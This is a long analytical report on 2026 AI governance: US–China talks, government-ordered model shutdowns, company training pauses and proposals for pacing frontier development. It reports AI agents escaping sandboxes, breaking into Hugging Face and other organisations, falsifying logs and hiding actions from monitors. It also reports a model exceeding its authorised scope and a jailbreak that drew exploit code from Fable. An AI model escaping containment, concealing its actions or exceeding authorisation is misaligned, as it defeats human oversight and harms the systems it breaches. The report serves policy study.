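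Former officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said another reason to talk was that Washington would learn about Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities. This may help persuade sceptics in Congress. It also confirms what some Chinese experts already suspected about joint testing.

Chinese experts were not asking for a general halt either. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested technical exchanges, joint exercises and a way to report incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted agreed red lines for AI in nuclear command systems because he thought a total ban there was unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would accept shared work on testing and early warning, but not rules the United States wrote alone.

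The Carnegie Endowment also rejected any exchange of chips for safety promises, and Sheehan says that the United States should walk away if that is all China wants. This is reasonable, since a government that accepts a safety rule only to get chips may not apply it carefully. But access to chips was the main benefit that MIRI's draft treaty offered China. Without it, a negotiator who wanted Beijing to accept limits would have to rely almost entirely on fear of AI itself, which Chinese officials seemed to feel less strongly than American ones.

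### The multilateral meetings

Other governments met several times in the first half of 2026, but no meeting is known to have produced a proposal for a halt. Governments at the February AI summit in Delhi did not adopt the first set of red lines that the Global Call had hoped for.

Two scientific reports gave governments evidence about the dangers without recommending policies. One was the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, whose 2026 edition reviewed research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks and an adviser to its government, cited the report in an essay published the day Trump's visit began. The think tank warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear and biological crises.

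Bengio and Maria Ressa also lead the UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members presented their first report in July. According to Brookings, they found that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They also warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Although Bengio and Ressa had each campaigned for red lines, the members made no recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel. That probably helps governments that disagree about policy to accept the same evidence, but it leaves the hardest decision to diplomats.

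Those diplomats met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states. The consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 submissions, and only governments ranked capacity-building first. Many of those governments have no frontier developers to restrain and worry more about being left without AI. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the EU warned of a race to the bottom. UN Secretary-General Guterres again called for controls on autonomous weapons. Brookings mentions no discussion of halting AI development, though some submissions may have asked for it. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

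In Shanghai later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated and presents as a way to help countries develop and use AI. No Western country signed. Experts at a Brookings meeting on 23 July doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific.

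Scientists and companies agreed on more than governments did. Researchers and officials prepared *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) at a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May, days after the Beijing summit. Its more than 100 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. All four scientists who convened the IDAIS meetings served on the steering committee.

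Several of the research priorities would matter for a halt. Contributors wanted tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and hides its abilities, and ways to check safety work that companies have handed over to AI systems. They also wanted tools to trace models with public weights, which they estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. A companion report lists "interruptibility" among its principles for AI agents, but the term refers to stopping an agent that is already running and doesn't cover preventing a company from training a new one.

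The Singapore Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", and its executive summary proposes no halt. It also explains that so many competitors could support it because they often lose little or no competitive advantage by sharing research on these subjects. Some of them would lose a great deal if development were halted.

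## Halts that took effect in 2026

No talks had produced a halt by the summer of 2026, but some AI work stopped that year. In June an American government order took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused parts of their training and testing after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. These halts were much smaller than the ones in the draft treaties, but they show how halts work in practice.

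### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, successors to the model that had alarmed officials in April. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending their software.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

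The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, and the order did not ban it from training new ones.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, triggered the halt. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

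Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's case is hard to judge because Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations were the job of CAISI, the government's testing institute. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the safeguards Fable had at launch and the improved ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but if Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers seem to have been less worried than the order implied.

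### Export law as an off switch

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations let BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

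Officials had often sent chip companies private letters like this about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter also stretched the meaning of an export, because Fable users receive answers to their questions but never the model's weights. BIS had long advised that such remote use is not an export, and its November rule on rented chips later met the same objection.

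Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the Commerce Department, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the 2018 law requires it to do before controlling an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said they didn't need to. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled, but Commerce withdrew the order while the case was pending.

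It is therefore unclear whether the US government can lawfully switch off a model. This made little practical difference, since a company facing criminal penalties with 90 minutes to decide will usually comply before disputing the legality. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

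The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

### The terms of release

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for use by a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he cited "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

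In return, according to Spencer Fane's account of Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming work than before. For future models that matter to national security, Anthropic promised the government early access, help from its staff and computing power for testing.

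Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping them. Lutnick seemed satisfied in September, when he said "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

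Some people suspected a political motive. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Commerce singled out its models although other models could apparently do the same things. The episode shows that Washington can stop the use of an American model within hours. A mutual halt with China would also require stopping training, which the episode does not show Washington could do.

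### OpenAI stops some of its training

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI concluded that it had to keep its safeguards ahead of its models and slow the models down when necessary.

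According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, immediately after the attack the company cut off its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release.

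On 7 August OpenAI announced a second reason to slow down. It could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it first published in 2023, required it to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The slowdown is probably close to what companies had in mind in Seoul in 2024, when they promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't keep tolerable.

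Much of OpenAI's work continued, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new security requirements. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level, judged its safeguards good enough for release, and said that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

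The new requirements included stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring of the models' activity. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack, which is not much for a company of its size.

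OpenAI also tested whether its models would repeat the attack. It gave them very hard tasks and left them an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test and set the passing standard. A model can also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which is why the Singapore scientists had asked for tests that work even when a model recognises them.

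### Eleven days in September

The second pause came within three weeks. On about 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed the paused training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

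During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to shut work down. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

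The exercise makes the August restart look premature. OpenAI had resumed its largest run once it was satisfied with its new security, but a month later its own agents could still get out. The exercise also makes a good case for pausing, because engineers found and repaired these flaws while the riskiest work was stopped.

By the end of September, OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. On 1 September, OpenAI had called the previous version, Astra, its most aligned model, partly because it was much better at staying within the scope of what people had authorised. Good results for one model are evidently weak evidence about its successor. Shelving a release only keeps a model from customers; the developer still has the weights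 and can go on training or using them.

### Anthropic's pauses and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. In August it still maintained that its safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in a 31 August post on its alignment and security work, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Some of its training may therefore already have been paused when it defended its safeguards earlier that month.

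Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that the aim was to avoid slowing development. The same reasoning appears in the debate between governments, where the concern is that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful.

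The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Under the new condition, nobody has to stop in a close race because nobody has a significant lead, even though that is when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is.

Both companies voluntarily paused some work within months of Transformer's headline, which made it look too pessimistic, and OpenAI didn't wait for its competitors. But they paused over security failures that engineers could repair in days or weeks, and a company can keep its lead in AI through a delay that short. The old pledge was meant for a harder case, in which a company doesn't know how to make its next model safe and might need years to find out. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether a company would stop in that case.

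### Who could check

Outsiders could confirm some of these halts much more easily than others.

| Halt | Length | What outsiders could see | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | The models were unavailable | How dangerous the flaw was |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Little before the announcement | That it stopped, and how much of it |
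| OpenAI's largest planned run | Ended 28 August | Almost nothing | That the new safeguards justified a restart |
| OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days from about 20 September | The announcements; the end came out 22 days late | That training stopped and the repairs worked |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Whether the public could use it | The test results |
| Anthropic's tests and training environments | Several weeks | Little before the post of 31 August | Which work stopped, and when |

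The Fable and Mythos halt is the easiest to verify, because any customer could notice that a model was unavailable, and a government institute tested the fix before the model was restored. Training happens inside a company, where customers can't see it, and a partial pause may be harder to verify than a full one. If OpenAI moved its chips from a forbidden training run to permitted ones, its data centres would have kept using about as much power as before.

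Two independent research bodies, METR and Redwood Research, did get some access to OpenAI. METR's August report covered the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's internal records. Earlier in the year, METR also carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system with Redwood, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

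That matters because OpenAI relied heavily on its monitors to justify restarting. The company told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its "production safeguards", the protections on the models it sells, but the two organisations said they had not verified this. Both pieces of work were about how the agents behaved and how well OpenAI could watch them, and neither is known to have included a check that the paused training had really stopped.

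In September both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. This could make the next pause easier to check if the evaluators can see training schedules as well as finished models. To confirm that a training run had stopped rather than moved to other machines, the evaluators would also need trustworthy records of what all the company's chips were computing.

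## Calls to slow down and the US–China dialogue, July–December 2026

A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, can't stay paused for long while its competitors carry on. On 28 July, employees of those companies and their rivals asked the US government to help with that problem in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

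### What the July letter asked for

The signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. According to Business Standard, the signatories feared that this could push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and wanted society to be able to "buy time" if it did. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi strongly endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but read it as preparation for later coordination.

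The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause. The new one specified no length, threshold or first step, which made it easier to sign. But this time the signatories included people who could slow development themselves, and they said competition prevented them from doing so. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no one was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government got involved. Others worried that such mechanisms might favour a few large companies over smaller ones.

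OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials. The letter was therefore less of a staff rebellion than the number of signatures suggests. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the government's recent restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models might be the reason.

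On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Amodei's three steps

Eight days later Amodei published a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for it: AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is his own forecast, and he runs one of the companies whose progress it depends on.

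Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He distinguishes pacing from a halt. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

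Amodei's first step is to embed evaluators in AI companies. A company would give an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

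In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He would still keep advanced chips from China and act against the theft of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

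A company can take only the first step on its own, and that step doesn't slow development. Evaluators can report that a company has broken a promise, but the promises that would limit its speed come in the later steps.

Altman agreed that the industry had to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither had endorsed the whole plan.

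In November Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, and provide for pacing the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

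thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the reasoning behind this. Anthropic hopes to lead the race so that competitors copy its safety practices, but a company that leads also makes the others run faster. Amodei admits the tension. The exchange is worth it only if the practices that competitors copy are good enough, and thezvi thinks Anthropic's are "woefully inadequate".

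### The companies at the Security Council

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written by the head of the Future of Life Institute for the institute, describes the week. On Monday 21 September, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council.

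They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests fell well short of the limits on speed that Amodei had proposed eleven days earlier. The Security Council could hardly have imposed such limits, since the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to require AI companies to get a license before developing a system, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement in particular.

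About 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee AI. OpenAI had suggested something similar in 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had replied that only member states could create it. The scientists were therefore appealing to UN member states, including the government most opposed to the idea.

### A ceiling measured by prediction

None of these proposals specified how to measure the frontier that companies were supposed to pace. In his 22 November essay "Perplexity and Intelligence", Pachocki suggested using perplexity and other measurements. He asked developers to commit to common limits based on them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

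A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure its perplexity, researchers take a text and look at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. They usually report the logarithm,

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are those probabilities. Better predictions give a lower L, and perfect ones would give zero.

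Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports the figures OpenAI disclosed. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored 0.91. Pachocki wrote that models developed powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once they scored below 0.8. He expects more such abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4. It would be 45% at 0.8 and about 50% at 0.68 to 0.7, the range that worries him.

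Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity doesn't weaken as training methods improve, because it applies to the trained model however little computation went into it. The disadvantage is that inspectors can count chips from outside, but measuring perplexity requires someone to test the model on a text that everyone accepts.

Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories use different test and training data, so they would first have to agree on how to compare scores. Small differences in score matter, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only 0.08 apart. Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit.

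Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,040 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its L is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,700, its L is 0.61, although it predicts no better. OpenAI staff replied that the essay wasn't a specific proposal and that adjusting for different token counts was easy. It probably is, since researchers can divide by the number of characters instead. Davidmanheim complains that a company acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to ask for the correction.

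The harder problem is that a limit on perplexity covers only part of what makes a model capable. Pachocki himself notes that letting a model reason step by step improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay at the limit and still make its models more dangerous through later training. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also thinks a developer could raise a model's measured perplexity without losing much useful ability. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures are easier to manipulate, but agrees that a limit on the first stage of training isn't enough.

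Stein-Perlman also objects to any cap on finished models, because researchers would keep finding better methods while the cap held. Capabilities could then jump as soon as developers lifted the cap or a rival stole the methods. He would cap computing power instead.

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody knows who would verify it. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A better monitor would help, but developers would still have to decide how reliable it must be before they went further. Without agreement on that, a temporary limit could become permanent, or companies could drop it when it became expensive.

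He thought the matter was urgent because AI might produce a wave of fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve. He accepted that competitors could see from the figures where OpenAI stands. Altman endorsed the essay. No other laboratory had publicly responded when Infobae reported on it the next day.

### Trump's answer

The White House had already chosen a different approach. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

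Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator, and he welcomed the accord for that reason. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. It also does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

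In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". November's midterm elections may make that position harder to maintain. The Democrats made large gains in both houses of Congress, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. But a bill to pace AI development would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

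### The September agreement with China

Trump was more willing to talk to Xi than to join a global scheme. When Xi visited the White House in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which their governments would discuss the risks and benefits of AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the American side said the first talks would take place in November. Bessent said later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

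China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" as an "important pathway". He presented it as part of steadier relations between the two countries and repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, an idea Trump had rejected a week earlier. The two governments could still exchange warnings without agreeing on who should write the world's rules, but any agreement that went further would reopen that dispute.

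The channel needs a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI.

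The channel suits accidents much better than attacks. A government that had ordered an attack would hardly announce it, but one whose company had lost control of an agent would want the other side to know that nobody had ordered anything. The warning could prevent retaliation, though not the accident itself. The channel also covers only the United States and China. It would not have to carry a warning about an incident like the one Australia reported, when it said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

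### Who tells the government

An AI accident will often come to light inside a company, which has to notice it and tell its government before officials can decide whether it is serious enough to report abroad. The company may not notice if AI agents conceal what they did. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

In the United States the second step has no federal legal basis. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would have required this stalled in Congress. The White House accord commits companies to fixing safety problems but doesn't require them to inform a regulator and sets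 no deadlines. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a working group, is developing ways to report incidents but has no regulatory powers.

State laws such as California's fill part of the gap, but they don't guarantee that federal officials hear in time to warn Beijing, and a state can't decide what the president should tell Xi.

Without a duty to report, a company may stay quiet because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity, or an order like the one that took Fable and Mythos offline. If officials might also pass its report to China, it has another reason to stay quiet. A legal duty would not remove those fears, but it would make silence risky too, and it could protect companies that report promptly.

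Officials also need people who can tell a minor fault from a dangerous one. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American testing institute at $15 million and that of its British counterpart at nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models the previous year and British developers released one.

China's government has more power over companies, but it faces the gap between expertise and authority that the Asia Society described. Many of the best Chinese experts work in institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. Officials from the internet regulator and the planning agency have visited laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, which suggests that Beijing is considering some restraint of its own. Lee and Hedlin recommend that Washington make its testing policy public and binding, and that an industry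 association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors. They want China to give its technical bodies a clear role in checking models, alongside the agencies that have authority over companies.

### Levels instead of red lines

Even with good reports, the two governments would need to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a response. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the think tank that warned in May about losing control of AI, argues for graded risk levels instead of fixed red lines, so that each degree of danger can have its own response.

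Rating models by level would suit an incident channel. Technical staff could handle the lower levels between themselves, and the highest could go straight to the presidents, as Sisson recommends for anything affecting nuclear command systems. Governments may be able to agree on when to contact each other even if they can't agree on what to forbid. Levels also allow for uncertainty, since officials can raise a model's rating as evidence arrives without declaring that it has crossed a line.

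Under a system of levels, a government can always place its own company's model one level lower, whereas a red line at least makes the dispute plain. Levels also restrain nobody unless the top one requires somebody to stop. Lee and Hedlin describe a scheme with such a requirement, which the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI are preparing. Developers could publish green-zone models in full. They would release yellow-zone models in stages, with access for vetted researchers, and suspend publication of red-zone models until a review was complete. Z.ai has also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, so it evidently considers the two ideas compatible. The scheme covers only publication, so a company could still train a red-zone model and use it privately.

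### Shenzhen

Bessent set out what he expected from the November talks in a speech on the 10th. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the two sides would share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Washington had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held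 a separate session of the dialogue that month, or whether the incident channel was working by 4 December.

Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview after he got home. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

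The agreement would cover a drone choosing a target or a system that shoots down incoming missiles if it requires humans to be involved in any military decision, but it would not cover most military uses of AI if it applies only to major operations. "Involved" is also vague, since it includes an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but the White House published its wording.

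According to EconoTimes, China's foreign ministry recorded Xi's appeal for human control and Trump's call for cooperation on super intelligence, but no specific safety mechanism. That is consistent with Bessent's version but does not confirm it. Until both governments publish the same wording, his interview is evidence of what US officials think they heard, and a weak basis for holding either military to a commitment. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

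### A first step, a hotline or a protected lead

Amodei applauded the hotline. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US–China relations would allow, though he saw some value in confidence-building talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a realistic first goal was for each side to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. The autumn's results roughly fit these modest hopes.

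The dialogue amounts to a hotline, and nothing the two governments agreed on obliges any developer to train less or wait longer. Bessent said as much in the interview about military decisions, when he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The dialogue could still matter later if it leads each government to require incident reports, which would give officials evidence of how often companies lose control of their systems. By early December Washington had not required such reports.

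Alberto reports that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. China's state-run *Global Times* accused the Americans of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold back Chinese AI. Critics could cite Amodei's own statement that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wants to keep the chip controls.

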